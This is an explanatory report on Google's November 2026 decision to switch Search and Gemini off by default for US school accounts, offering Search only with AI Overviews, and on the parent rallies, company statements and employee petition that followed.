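# Google's response to the November 2026 school AI protests, and what districts and officials did next

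## What Google announced on 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Google announced that Search and its Gemini chatbot products will be off for every American K-12 student account (kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18) until the people who run a school's accounts turn them on. A school that turns Search on will also get AI-written answers, because Google offers schools no version of Search without them. Critics called this an ultimatum. On 11 November parents, students and teachers rallied at Google offices in Chicago, New York, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and other cities. School districts, elected officials and some Google employees also took positions on the plan.

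Many US school districts use Google Workspace for Education, a package of school accounts and apps. Students hand in work through one of those apps, Google Classroom, and many of them do so on Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, an Associated Press report, called Google by far the dominant provider of education technology to US schools and cited the company's figure of 150 million students and teachers on Classroom worldwide.

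### AI Overviews, AI Mode, Gemini and Guided Learning

AI Overviews are the summaries that appear above the links on a Google results page. Google's software writes them from material it finds across the web. Google added them to its main search product in 2024, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Overviews appear without the user asking for them, and users cannot turn them off. Google offers a "web" filter that shows only links, but users reach it through a submenu after running the search, when the overview is already on the screen, as Grabenstein (2026) reported for PBS News in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*.

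AI Mode is a chatbot-style search with its own tab, next to "News" and "Images". It keeps track of earlier questions, so a student can ask for an answer and then ask for a longer one. It also accepts files, and if a student attaches a photo of a worksheet to any Google search, Google automatically moves the search into AI Mode. Since May 2026, every AI Overview has also had a box for follow-up questions at the bottom, and typing in it leads to AI Mode.

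Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and its stand-alone chatbot. Google also offers Gemini Notebook, a separate AI tool, and Gemini in Classroom, a tab inside Google Classroom. Schools control the chatbot and both of these tools separately from Search. Common Sense Media treated this as the critical difference between the chatbot and the search engine, because parents and schools could already turn Gemini off but could not turn off the AI in Search.

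Guided Learning is a style of response that leads a student through a problem in steps instead of giving the answer. Google first offered it in Gemini and promised in November to extend it to Search.

### What a district administrator could already switch off

In practice, districts control students' school accounts. Google says in its guide to AI in education that school IT administrators manage these accounts and can turn individual services on or off, with parental consent for services outside the core Workspace package. They do this in the Admin console, a set of web pages for managing accounts. An administrator sorts accounts into organisational units and turns each service on or off for each unit. A unit inherits its settings from the unit above it unless the administrator overrides them. A district with separate units for its high schools and elementary schools can therefore give a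 tool to 16-year-olds but not to 8-year-olds.

Search already has a switch of this kind, labelled "Search and Assistant", under "Additional Google services". When it is off, students can still use some Search features, including AI Overviews, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, although an administrator could reasonably expect the switch to turn Search off. Google stops using information from students' school accounts in Search and saves nothing to those accounts, so the results are close to what someone who hasn't signed in would see. Administrators can also force SafeSearch on from the same page of settings, but it filters explicit material such as pornography and doesn't affect whether an AI summary appears.

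So the existing switch protects some student data but doesn't remove any AI. Common Sense Media checked the controls in July and also found no setting that kept Search but removed AI Overviews and AI Mode. A school could disable Search on its Chromebooks, but students could still reach it through the browser. It could also block google.com, but students would lose the ordinary search links too. A district that objected to the AI features could block the whole site, install another company's filter, or accept them.

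The all-or-nothing choice therefore predates the November announcement. Google added its own block, which applies unless someone lifts it.

### The July tests

Google had faced growing pressure over AI in Search since the summer. On 14 July Common Sense Media gave both AI Overviews and AI Mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Its researchers had run more than 2,600 test interactions with SafeSearch on between 19 May and 1 July, using accounts they had registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old.

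In the homework tests, the researchers submitted 180 tasks, a mix of maths problem sets and humanities essays, and AI Mode completed all of them. The researchers added up their prompts across test accounts, so there may have been fewer than 180 different assignments. In the accuracy tests, the AI features gave substantially different answers to more than four in ten history questions when a tester asked again.

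Common Sense Media's most serious findings concerned children at risk. It failed Google Search on all five of its "Red Lines", or categories of severe harm: suicide and self-harm; sexual exploitation and synthetic media such as deepfakes; reinforcing beliefs detached from reality; disordered eating; and access to dangerous substances. In 214 test prompts per feature, the researchers judged that the child needed a hotline number or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one 58% of the time, and AI Mode 77%. Some answers recommended an eating disorder helpline that had shut down in 2023.

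The verdict of five failures covers both features, which performed differently. AI Mode gave a hotline or referral in response to 96% of statements about suicide, just above the 95% minimum set by Common Sense Media. The failure was due to AI Overviews, which caught 71% of explicit statements and about half of indirect ones. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at the nonprofit, took the gap as a sign that Google already had safer technology and had chosen not to use it in the more popular feature. He told PBS News that he did not know why, but guessed that the reasons were cost and speed.

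Google rejected the findings. It told the trade newspaper Education Week that it could not replicate many of the results and that its own testing had produced better answers (Klein, 2026, *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*). A spokesman said the researchers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike the way people really search. Google also argued that assuming from an ambiguous query that someone was in a mental health crisis could do harm. Common Sense Media argues that offering help to someone who does not need it does no harm, while missing someone who does can be fatal. The two papers it cites in support are about a slightly different question, whether asking people about suicide harms them.

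Some of Google's complaint seems fair. Testers made many of the prompts oblique to test the limits of detection. They also used family accounts managed through Family Link, Google's parental-control service, rather than school-issued ones, so the percentages may not carry over exactly to a classroom Chromebook. But a maths problem set is unambiguous, and the homework result is the most relevant to schools.

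Common Sense Media (2026) asked Google to turn off Search's AI features by default for minors, give schools and families controls over them, and provide consistent crisis responses to searches about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also advised elementary schools to keep pupils off Google Search. Google replied at the time that parents could already "turn Search off", and in November it offered schools much the same option.

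### Gemini arrives in Classroom

The second source of pressure was the chatbot. In August Google opened the Gemini tab in Google Classroom to students of all ages. Previously, only students aged 18 and over had access by default. Students could use it to turn course materials into flashcards, make practice quizzes and study guides, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images.

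Jiang (2026) explained in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off. News reports tended to shorten the change to "Google turned on Gemini for K-12 students", which overstates it a little. Google had announced the plan in a blog post in June, and it defended itself by saying that schools had had time to prepare and that administrators could turn the tab off at any time.

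Many schools had not noticed the June post. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that districts normally vet a tool before adopting it, but here they had to decide almost at once whether to prohibit one that students already had. By contrast, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default for school accounts, and an administrator has to turn it on for students, who must be at least 13.

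In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney wrote that Google had made adoption the default when it should have required permission. He added that Google had announced a similar default for the start of the 2025 school year but didn't go through with it. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest districts, put moratoriums on AI use by younger students while they worked out rules.

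### The blog post of 3 November

Chris Phillips, Google's vice president and general manager of education, wrote the announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). It opens with Guided Learning. Its one-line summary lists the new teaching features first and an "evolving" approach to school controls second, and does not indicate that Google is turning off Search. The passage on controls is short, and Schwartz (2026) quoted it at length in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, a post on a news site for the search industry.

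Phillips says that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms". He says that Google has listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that it is changing the controls for Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. All four will be "entirely off" by default for K-12 students, and only a school's administrators can switch them on.

Google reversed its August policy on the three Gemini products. They will be off by default instead of on, so a district that does nothing will have no chatbot. This is roughly what Torney and Reich had asked for, and it brings Google close to Microsoft's practice. Only administrators can turn the products on, so a teacher who wants Gemini for one class will have to ask one.

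When the old "Search and Assistant" switch was off, students could still search as if signed out, and they still got AI Overviews. For Search, the word "entirely" in the new policy has to mean that students cannot search with Google at all when the service is off. Phillips confirmed this to The New York Times, saying that students would see a message from their school that search was not available. Google put off explaining how it will enforce this and what will happen to the old switch, but Phillips promised to "share more specifics with schools in the coming months" so that they would have time to prepare.

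The rest of the post describes Guided Learning, in which Search will take a student through a problem step by step when Google's systems recognise a request for certain kinds of homework help. Phillips gave the examples of a student who pastes in a complex physics problem and one who asks for help with a book report. Both would get prompts to think the matter through instead of going straight to the answer. Google planned to pilot the feature in selected US schools later in November, collect comments from teachers, and expand to other districts in the following months. It was also bringing Guided Learning to assignments in Google Classroom, as Ross (2026) noted in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, published in a newsletter for educators.

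This responds directly to the 180 completed homework tasks, and if it works it would deal with a real part of the complaint. But it takes effect only if Search recognises the request as homework, and of a type that Google has covered. The feature's record in Gemini is also a reason for caution. When Common Sense Media tested the school version of the chatbot in January 2026, Torney wrote, students could easily switch out of Guided Learning, and Gemini would write full essays on request. Google may have made the Search version stricter. Guided Learning also has no obvious bearing on the crisis prompts, where the tests had found the worst failures.

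### No Search without AI

Phillips told reporters that a school cannot have Search without AI, but he did not state this outright in the post. The post listed four products, each with its own control, so a reader could think that a district would be free of AI if it turned Search on and left the three Gemini products off. "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated," Phillips told The New York Times, in a passage that Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026) reproduced. If a school had banned AI, its students "will not have access to search". At a virtual briefing on Monday 2 November, the day before the post, he had presented this as an option. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* quotes him as saying that a school that simply wanted AI off had "the choice to not have Search on at all".

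Those remarks caused their own misunderstanding. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*, for instance, wrongly reported that schools declining to enable AI tools such as Notebook would also lose Search. Google corrected this on X the same Tuesday. A school can turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still keep Search, but only with AI Overviews and AI Mode included.

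| What a school might want for its students | Before the change | Under the November policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and Gemini Notebook | Administrators can turn them on or off | Off until an administrator turns them on |
| Gemini tab in Classroom | On by default since August, if the district already allowed the Gemini app or Notebook | Off until an administrator turns it on |
| Google Search with AI Overviews and AI Mode | Available; the "Search and Assistant" switch only detaches it from the account | Off until an administrator turns it on |
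| Google Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode | No Google setting for it | No Google setting for it |

The protests were about the policy in the last row, which covers AI Overviews as well as AI Mode, the chatbot-like feature that students used for homework. If Google had only refused to remove the AI Mode tab, a school could have told students to avoid it, and those who did would have had ordinary results. But an overview appears whether or not the student wants one. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) likewise described the policy as cutting off Google Search altogether for schools that do not want AI Overviews to appear.

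Google will turn off the AI features in Search for students by default, as Common Sense Media asked in July, but it did not provide the control the nonprofit had also requested. The AI features will be off unless a school acts, but only because the rest of Search will be off too.

### When the change takes effect

Reports gave different start dates. An article by the California news organisation EdSource, republished in LA School Report, said the block would begin in January. Slashdot and McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, both drew on The New York Times and said "early next year". Phillips himself wrote only of "the coming months". On 6 November, EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) reported that Google had set no effective date.

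These are compatible if "early next year" is a target and not a fixed date. It is safest to say that Google intended to make the change in early 2027 and had not published a day for it. January is possible, but EdSource did not quote Google in support of that month. Google dropped its 2025 plan for Gemini after announcing it, so this target is not certain either.

Student accounts therefore still worked under the old settings when the rallies took place on 11 November, and districts were arguing over a rule that had not yet taken effect in any classroom. Google had not relaxed the rule by 1 December, when Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, still described schools' choice as Google Search with AI or no Google Search.

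## The 11 November rallies and Google's answer

On Wednesday 11 November, eight days after the announcement, parents' groups held rallies outside Google offices across the country. The national call, Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, appeared on 9 November on a website for parents' campaigns and listed six places: Cambridge in Massachusetts, New York, Chicago, Boulder, Portland in Oregon, and the Venice neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Eight groups signed it, including single-state groups such as Illinois Families for Public Schools and the Massachusetts AI Action Network, and groups such as Schools Beyond Screens that campaign against classroom technology more generally. The 11th was Veterans Day, when many students have no school, and the organisers told parents to bring their children.

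The NPR report *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) also gives the number of cities as six. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) lists Durham as well, which would make seven. The organisers had offered to add any city with a Google office and a few willing parents, so Durham may have joined late.

The New York crowd was small. Pak, who plainly sided with the protesters and so is unlikely to have undercounted, put it at about 50. The organisers had set a modest standard for turnout: "Ten parents with signs is a story. Fifty is a movement." The youngest speaker was four years old. Local television and radio reporters came, as did Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, and David Siffert, a newly elected member of the state assembly.

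In Chicago, students, parents and school board members stood in the rain outside Google's office with Illinois Families for Public Schools, Seminera (2026) reported in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine*, for the education news site Chalkbeat. Their slogan was "we don't want your Gemini", although the dispute was now about Search, and Google had promised a week earlier to leave the Gemini chatbot off unless a district asked for it.

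### What the protesters wanted

In their national call, the organisers urged school boards and elected officials to stop giving technology companies more say over schools than parents and teachers have. This was the call's only request, and it did not include any particular change by Google. To support it, the organisers accused Google of strong-arming schools and cited a lawsuit that a family had filed the day after the announcement, alleging that Google's AI had harmed their 13-year-old daughter through her school Chromebook. They also argued that there was no evidence that Chromebooks, Google Classroom or Gemini had improved learning.

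Carrillo and Schmitz reported a more specific demand, that Google let schools have Search without AI. More than 550 Google employees asked for the same thing in a petition. Jodi Carreon, a mother in Southern California who runs Schools Beyond Screens, at first thought Google was granting it. She told NPR she was excited when she read that schools could turn AI features off for students. Then it became clear that students would lose ordinary search too.

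Some of the New York protesters wanted much more than a switch. Their banner read "Keep AI out of our schools", and the coalition behind the rally wants a moratorium, or temporary ban, on AI in the city's schools. Siffert was not troubled by the threat to withhold Search, and said schools could drop Google entirely and find another service. A group called Class Struggle Education Workers attacked the teachers' unions for working with AI companies. That same morning, the American Federation of Teachers had promoted an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on safety and privacy in schools. Kelly Clancy of the AI Moratorium Coalition complained that the search tool her child used in Google Classroom did more than return results, and responded to the child like a flattering chatbot.

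Google could not have satisfied all of these people. A setting that removed AI Overviews and AI Mode from school accounts would have done little for a parent who wanted the school to stop using Google's products. But Google could grant or refuse the demand for Search without AI, so that demand is the fairest test of its replies.

### Google's statements to the press

Google first replied to its critics on 3 November, before the rallies and within hours of the announcement. It posted on X that the change gave schools "more choice, not less", because administrators could choose to enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search. Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, quoted the post in Fortune on 6 November. Google's correction of mistaken reports about Gemini was useful to districts that had misunderstood the policy, but the post only restated the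 policy for those that wanted the links without the summaries. Farrell (2026) called the reply "tepid" in the headline *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage*.

Some reporters thought Google had made concessions that week. Eng (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* on 9 November that Google had "retreated on the Gemini part" after the backlash, but that the condition on AI Overviews remained. There is little evidence of a retreat, because Phillips had already listed Gemini and Search separately in the original blog post. Google corrected a misreading of his remarks to The New York Times but did not change the written policy.

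For the same article, Eng asked Google about the coming protest and why it would not offer schools a search engine without AI. Google's representatives answered neither question and referred Axios to the 3 November blog post, where Eng found no answer either. Two days before the rallies, Google had restated its policy but declined to defend the part people were about to protest.

When NPR asked for comment for a 13 November article, Google again pointed to its original announcement, this time to a sentence describing its goal as giving school leaders "the control and confidence to use AI products" as they see fit. That sentence is about schools that want to use AI and is of little use to a school that has decided against it. NPR also asked whether the policy had anything to do with recent antitrust cases, and Google did not respond.

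Google gave its fullest statement to the Associated Press, which published it on 27 November in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). The company said it hears the concerns of parents and teachers about students using AI to "shortcut learning" and shares their goal of helping students learn. It then discussed Guided Learning, saying, "We are actively building these experiences in partnership with educators," and added that it was listening closely.

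Here Google finally responded to one of the protesters' complaints, the one about learning. Parents had asked for less AI in Search, but Google instead offered them AI that behaves more like a tutor. The AP reported that Google still insisted AI Overviews are an integral part of Search and that it cannot separate the two.

The offer was not new either. Google had announced Guided Learning for Search on 3 November, and had used similar language before that. *AI and learning*, a Google blog post about its education products, described models "developed in partnership with learning experts" and a Guided Learning option in Gemini that helps people "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away". The 27 November statement described a new product in similar terms, but gave no date and included no new setting or change to the rule.

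### Whether Google changed its position

Google did not change its position on AI in Search. The best evidence is the AP report of 27 November, which includes a company statement and describes what Google still refuses to offer. Later coverage, including Merod's report of 1 December, is consistent with this. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026), published in Chalkbeat on 7 December, described an ultimatum that was still in effect.

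News coverage can easily give a different impression because reporters used "backtracked" for two separate events. Eng used it for the supposed retreat over Gemini. Ortutay and colleagues used it for the change of default, which is accurate because Google did reverse its August policy on Gemini. The table separates the default from the bundling of AI with Search and from the offer of Guided Learning.

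| | Before 3 November | Announced on 3 November | At the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for student accounts | Gemini tab on in districts that already allowed the Gemini app or Notebook; Search available | Gemini products and Search off until an administrator turns them on | Same plan, not yet in force |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode inside Search | No Google setting to remove them | No Google setting to remove them | No Google setting to remove them |
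| Guided Learning in Search | Not offered | Pilot in selected schools promised for later in November | Not yet available |

Google announced the new default eight days before the rallies, so the rallies cannot have caused it, though the August outcry over Gemini and the September moratoriums may well have contributed. CBS News reported on 3 November that Google made the decision after surveying school administrators and teachers. By early December, Google had responded to the rallies only with a statement.

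Google had promised to begin the Guided Learning pilot in November, but it is less certain whether it did. On 27 November, Ortutay and colleagues described the feature as "not yet available". They may have meant that the public could not use it, in which case a handful of schools could already have been trying it. But in the same article Google described experiences it was still building, and it would have had good reason to mention a pilot already under way. The pilot had probably not started, which would mean that Google was three days from missing the first deadline it had set itself.

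### Google's case

Google has not defended the policy at length, so readers have to piece together its case from remarks scattered over several months. That case is better than the company's silence in November suggests.

Phillips described AI as "deeply integrated" with Search. That is true in at least one sense, since Google has used machine learning to rank ordinary links for about a decade, and a search engine with no AI would be a different and worse product. But the protesters objected to text that Google's software writes, not to the ranking, and Google already lets people avoid some of that text. Eng noted that a user can suppress the AI response to a single query by typing "-ai" after it, and the "web" filter shows only links. Google does not offer a way to make that choice once for a whole school, though some districts have since found their own ways to hide the summaries. Deep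 integration explains why a separate version for schools would take work and why Google might not want to maintain one, but it does not mean that Google couldn't build one.

Google's claim that administrators gain a choice is better supported. Unlike the old switch, the new one will turn Search off, and a district could leave Search off only in its elementary schools. From early 2027, a district that takes no action will keep younger pupils off Google Search, as Common Sense Media advises.

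Ross, writing for teachers, pointed out that schools that turn off Google Search can use other search engines, though a district would have to check their AI features, their privacy practices and whether they work with its other systems. Google's defenders and Siffert both think schools can manage without Google Search. NPR found that other advocates of low-tech classrooms were less confident. They accept that losing the ability to "Google" something will be a problem for teachers.

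Google also argues that AI in Search is good for students. In July a Google spokesman, Davis Thomson, told Education Week (2026) that the AI features were "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn", and that they added layers of protection to the safeguards already in Search. Common Sense Media's finding that 75% of children already use AI when they look for information gives this argument some support. Students who see no AI on a school laptop will often use it on a phone soon afterwards. If they are going to use it anyway, a version that makes them work through a physics problem is better than one that gives them the solution, and school is a sensible place to learn the difference.

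That argument depends on Guided Learning working, and on students not being able to leave it when they are in a hurry. It is also an argument for persuading districts to turn AI on. A district that finds it convincing could accept AI Overviews even if neighbouring districts were allowed to refuse them. Google has explained why it offers AI to schools and why removing it would be awkward, but it has given no educational reason for refusing Search to a school that wants only the links.

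### Other explanations for the policy

Google would not explain its decision, so reporters asked other people. Documents support parts of some of their explanations, but none of those documents shows why Google made the decision.

The most specific explanation came from Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, much of it on education and on ethical standards for AI, and left in 2022. She told NPR that the policy might be about a court case. Online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law in Washington, DC, saying that AI Overviews damaged their businesses. Antitrust law restricts tying, in which a company with market power makes customers take a second product to get the first. Tying requires two products, so the publishers' argument depended on persuading the court that AI Overviews and Search were separate.

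According to Pizzo, the judge decided that Search and its AI were an integrated product and dismissed the cases. Google won about a month before it announced the school policy. Pizzo argued that if Google now gave schools an off switch, that would be evidence that Search and its AI can be separated, which "undermines the win they just had in court".

The suits and their dismissal are documented, but the link to schools is Pizzo's inference, and she had left the company four years before the decision. NPR put the theory to antitrust experts, who were not entirely convinced but did not dismiss it either, which seems about right. Phillips's phrase "deeply integrated" is close to what Pizzo says the judge found, and a company that had just won on that point would want its executives to be careful. But Google had refused to let schools remove AI Overviews well before the ruling, as Common Sense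 Media found in July. The win therefore can't be why Google bundled the summaries with search, though a pending lawsuit could have given it the same reason to keep them bundled. Publishers could also already cite the "-ai" trick and the "web" filter as evidence that Google can leave the summaries out. A switch made for thousands of school districts would be more striking evidence, so the theory is still plausible, but weaker than it first seems.

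Several politicians and officials gave a simpler explanation, that Google is using its hold on search to push AI into schools. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused Google of using a monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made much the same accusation. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg that Google was "doubling down" to get people to use AI, but he presented this as a guess.

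Google's dominance in schools and the effect of the policy are well documented, but the intention is conjecture. If Google had wanted only to get as many students as possible using its AI, the August default would have served it better than the new one, which leaves the AI off wherever a district fails to act. One could reply that by November the old default had become too damaging to keep, and that bundling Search with AI gave administrators a strong reason to turn the AI back on. The charge of coercion fits the bundle much better than the default, since the bundle encourages districts to turn the AI on while the default leaves it off.

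Google's commercial interest in AI Overviews is easier to show. When Axios asked in 2025 why users could not turn them off for good, Google representative Mara Harris said people found them "so helpful that they come back and search on Google more often". Her defence of the product also described why it is valuable to the company. Harris was talking about users in general, and her comment does not show whether Google expects the same of schoolchildren.

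Rogelberg quotes an internal Google presentation from November 2020, now a court exhibit, about the benefits of getting students used to Google's products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." NBC News reported on this and other internal documents in January 2026, as evidence that Google saw schools as a "pipeline of future users". A Google spokesperson said at the time that the documents "mischaracterized our work".

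The presentation is good evidence that someone at Google thought about schoolchildren as future customers in 2020 and wrote it down for colleagues, but it says little about the policy of November 2026, because it is six years old and predates AI Overviews by more than three years. The motive it describes doesn't clearly favour the policy either. A company that wants children to grow up with Google Search takes a considerable risk when it turns it off in their schools and invites administrators to look for something else. Rogelberg's experts raised the same problem, that Google could weaken its own place in the classroom.

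José Antonio Bowen, a former president of Goucher College who advises on classroom technology, gave Rogelberg a more mundane explanation. He suggested that Google and other companies are streamlining their products and building AI into all of them, which must reduce their internal costs. Bowen gave no figures, and Google has not said what a separate version of Search for schools would cost. Still, this explanation needs the fewest assumptions of any offered, because it requires only that Google did not want to run a second search engine, whether or not it had a plan for schools.

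Google may also simply have handled the announcement badly. Hank Thiele, a school superintendent in Illinois who has worked with the company for almost two decades, told NPR that the "AI or nothing" approach may have seriously damaged the trust Google had built in education. He expected the company to listen to feedback eventually. "Google should have just plainly said, 'Our bad,'" he said. Poor messaging can explain the confusion over Gemini, which Google cleared up in a day, but not the refusal to offer Search without AI. Google was still defending that refusal more than three weeks later, by then against some of its own staff as well.

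## The petition by Google employees

In a petition called "Let Students Search", Google employees asked the company's leaders to let schools turn off AI features "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole". Many of the parents at the rallies wanted the same thing. The Alphabet Workers Union brought the petition and made it public on Thursday 19 November, eight days after the rallies, according to *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026).

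### How the petition began and grew

No outlet reported when staff began signing the petition. The signers complain about press coverage of Google's decision, so they must have written it after 3 November, and it circulated for about two weeks at most before the union published it. Some staff may have signed before the rallies and some after. They were reacting to the same announcement as the parents, and there is no evidence that the rallies prompted them.

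The union is affiliated with the Communications Workers of America, a large American trade union, and organises both contractors and direct employees of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Quartz (2026) reported in July that it had about 1,400 members. That is too few to bargain for the whole company, so the union relies heavily on petitions, rallies and press statements.

The petition was a union campaign, although some of the signers may well not be members. Some reports gave the union less prominence than Young did. Washenko (2026) credited "employees" in the headline, *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*, and the union in the summary underneath. Ortutay and colleagues, writing for the Associated Press, referred to "hundreds of Google employees" and did not mention the union, so a reader could take the petition for a spontaneous revolt.

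The first published count was more than 500 signatories. Bloomberg then reported more than 540, including both employees and contractors. On 21 November, Carrillo and Schmitz reported for NPR that the number had passed 550. Growth is hard to measure because every figure is a minimum, but it seems to have been about a tenth in the first two days. Ortutay and colleagues gave no new total on 27 November.

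The union addressed the petition to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet; Elizabeth Hamon Reid, who runs Search; and Chris Phillips, who announced the policy and runs Google's education business and Geo, its maps division. Reid's engineers would presumably have to build any version without AI. The union says Phillips oversees 3,800 people.

### The signers' argument

The passage that Ortutay and colleagues quoted begins with the signers calling the press coverage of the decision "poor" and saying it makes Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI". They don't say whether they blame the journalists or their own company. They also tactfully avoid telling the executives who made the decision outright that Google is punishing anyone.

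Better messaging would not fully answer the complaint. Google had already corrected the mistaken reports about Gemini, but the impression of punishment remained.

On the decision itself, the signers point out that many students, parents and educators have concerns about AI in the classroom, and they cite the districts' bans and moratoriums as evidence. They say employees have a duty to "respect the user, and listen to them" when users are worried about a Google product. This argument doesn't depend on the users being right, so an employee who thinks AI Overviews are good for children could sign the petition, as long as he or she also thinks schools should be able to refuse them.

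Young describes two further arguments. The first is that the decision goes against Google's stated mission, which is to put the world's information in order and let everyone use it. Google could reply that nobody loses access to information, since a school can turn Search on, and a student at a school that doesn't can use another search engine. That reply is fair about information in general but less convincing about Google's own product, which the company would be withholding from children because their school did not want a summary at the top of the page.

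The other principle is that educators should be free to choose how to bring AI into their lessons. Phillips had invoked the same principle in support of the policy when he wrote that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. Google and the signers disagree about what counts as control. Google considers it enough that administrators can turn a whole product on or off, while the signers want them to be able to turn off just the AI part.

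The union also said that the policy endangers Google's reputation with school districts, teachers, students and parents, whom it described as key clients of the education team. Losing business, it argued, would threaten the job security of staff. Rob Rose, a software engineer on that team and a union member, said that decisions like this "erode the trust schools place in Google", and that the workers who build and support the products bear the consequences.

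This forecast had some basis. On the day the union published the petition, Rubin, in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*, cited a New York Times report that New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were weighing other search engines. But changing search engines is a much smaller step than giving up Chromebooks and Classroom, and no outlet has reported that Google has cut education jobs over the policy. The union also had a reason to connect the schools dispute to job security, which was its main campaign of the year.

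Parul Koul, a software engineer at Google and the union's president, was blunter than the petition. She said that decisions about AI in a classroom belong to its educators and not to "the executives who stand to profit from its expanded use". She also objected to Google using its workers' labour "to override the judgment of the teachers and students who rely on it". The union warns that the policy will lose Google business. Executives could still profit if AI makes money across Search as a whole while the education team loses customers, but neither Koul nor the union gave figures for either effect.

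Koul called on Google to "reverse this decision". Taken literally, that would also undo the part of the November policy that critics had welcomed, the promise to leave Gemini off until a school asks for it. The petition's actual request is narrower, and Google could grant it by adding one setting for schools that turn Search on, without changing any default that Phillips announced.

### Whether any signer disputed that AI and Search are inseparable

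In the published statements, no signer directly disputed Google's claim that it cannot separate AI Overviews from Search. Their request implies that they think it can, but none of the quoted passages explains how Google could build the setting, how long it would take or what it would cost.

The signers and the union treat the policy as a choice by executives that other executives could reverse, and they don't discuss the engineering. That may have been sensible, since they could ask for the setting without having to show that it would be easy to build. They may also have avoided the subject because employees can't freely discuss in public how Search works internally.

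Even so, their silence limits the petition's value as evidence. Rose works on education products, and the reports do not identify Koul's team. If an engineer from Reid's division said publicly that Search could run without the summaries, that would be much stronger evidence than a petition from 550 colleagues whose jobs are unknown.

Better evidence on this point comes from outside Google. Rubin found that some districts and web-filtering firms were hiding Google's AI summaries from students months before the November announcement. Their tools show that a results page still works without the summary, which is enough for a school that only wants the summary gone. They don't show that Google could easily stop producing it, because they hide text on students' screens without changing what happens on Google's servers.

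### The signers as a share of the workforce

Quartz gave Alphabet's global workforce in July as nearly 191,000. Against that figure, 550 signers are about 0.3%, or one person in 350.

The true share is probably smaller, because the signers include contractors but the headcount covers only Alphabet's own employees. Fortune (2025) reported that contract staff became the majority of Alphabet's global workforce in 2018. If they still are, Alphabet has more than 380,000 employees and contractors, and fewer than one in 700 of them had signed.

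The 550 could make up at most about one in seven of the 3,800 people Phillips oversees, and only if all of them worked under him. A share that large would be a serious problem for him, but the union has not published a breakdown by division, and reporters have identified only Rose as a member of the education team.

Other recent appeals by Google staff are a fairer comparison, since all of them depended on people choosing to sign. Tech Policy Press described a petition from early 2026 against contracts with ICE and CBP, the US immigration and border agencies. In April Quartz (2026) reported an appeal to Pichai over AI work for the Pentagon, and in July the union delivered its petition for protection against layoffs.

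| Subject of the appeal | Date in 2026 | Signers | Share of 191,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against layoffs | July | More than 4,500 | 2.4% |
| Contracts with ICE and CBP | Early in the year | 1,500 | 0.8% |
| AI work for the Pentagon | April | 600 | 0.3% |
| Search without AI for schools | November | More than 550 | 0.3% |

The schools petition ranks last, but it had also had very little time to gather signatures. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* lists a demand added in September 2025, so the layoffs petition had been open for at least ten months by July. It also concerned the signers' own jobs. The November policy applies only to American schools, and many of Alphabet's employees live in other countries or work on products that no school uses. More than 500 people still signed within about two weeks, which suggests real concern among some of the staff.

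### Opinion inside Google

The petition shows that several hundred people who work for Google wanted the company to offer schools what it had said it could not offer, and that at least one of them helps build its education products. The signers were self-selected and nobody has published a survey of other employees, so the petition can't be used to judge what most employees think.

The other 99.7% of employees did not necessarily support the policy. Some will never have seen the petition, and others may agree with it but dislike the union or have no interest in American schools. Most of the union's members had not signed by 21 November either. If all 550 signers were members, they would make up only about two in five of the membership.

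Fear may also have kept the number down. Tech Policy Press reported that Google had fired 28 workers, and then roughly 20 more, in what those workers say was retaliation for an earlier protest. It identified two signers of the immigration petition by first name only, to protect them. Contractors may have more to lose. In the Fortune report, a worker who rated AI answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic said the firm introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions.

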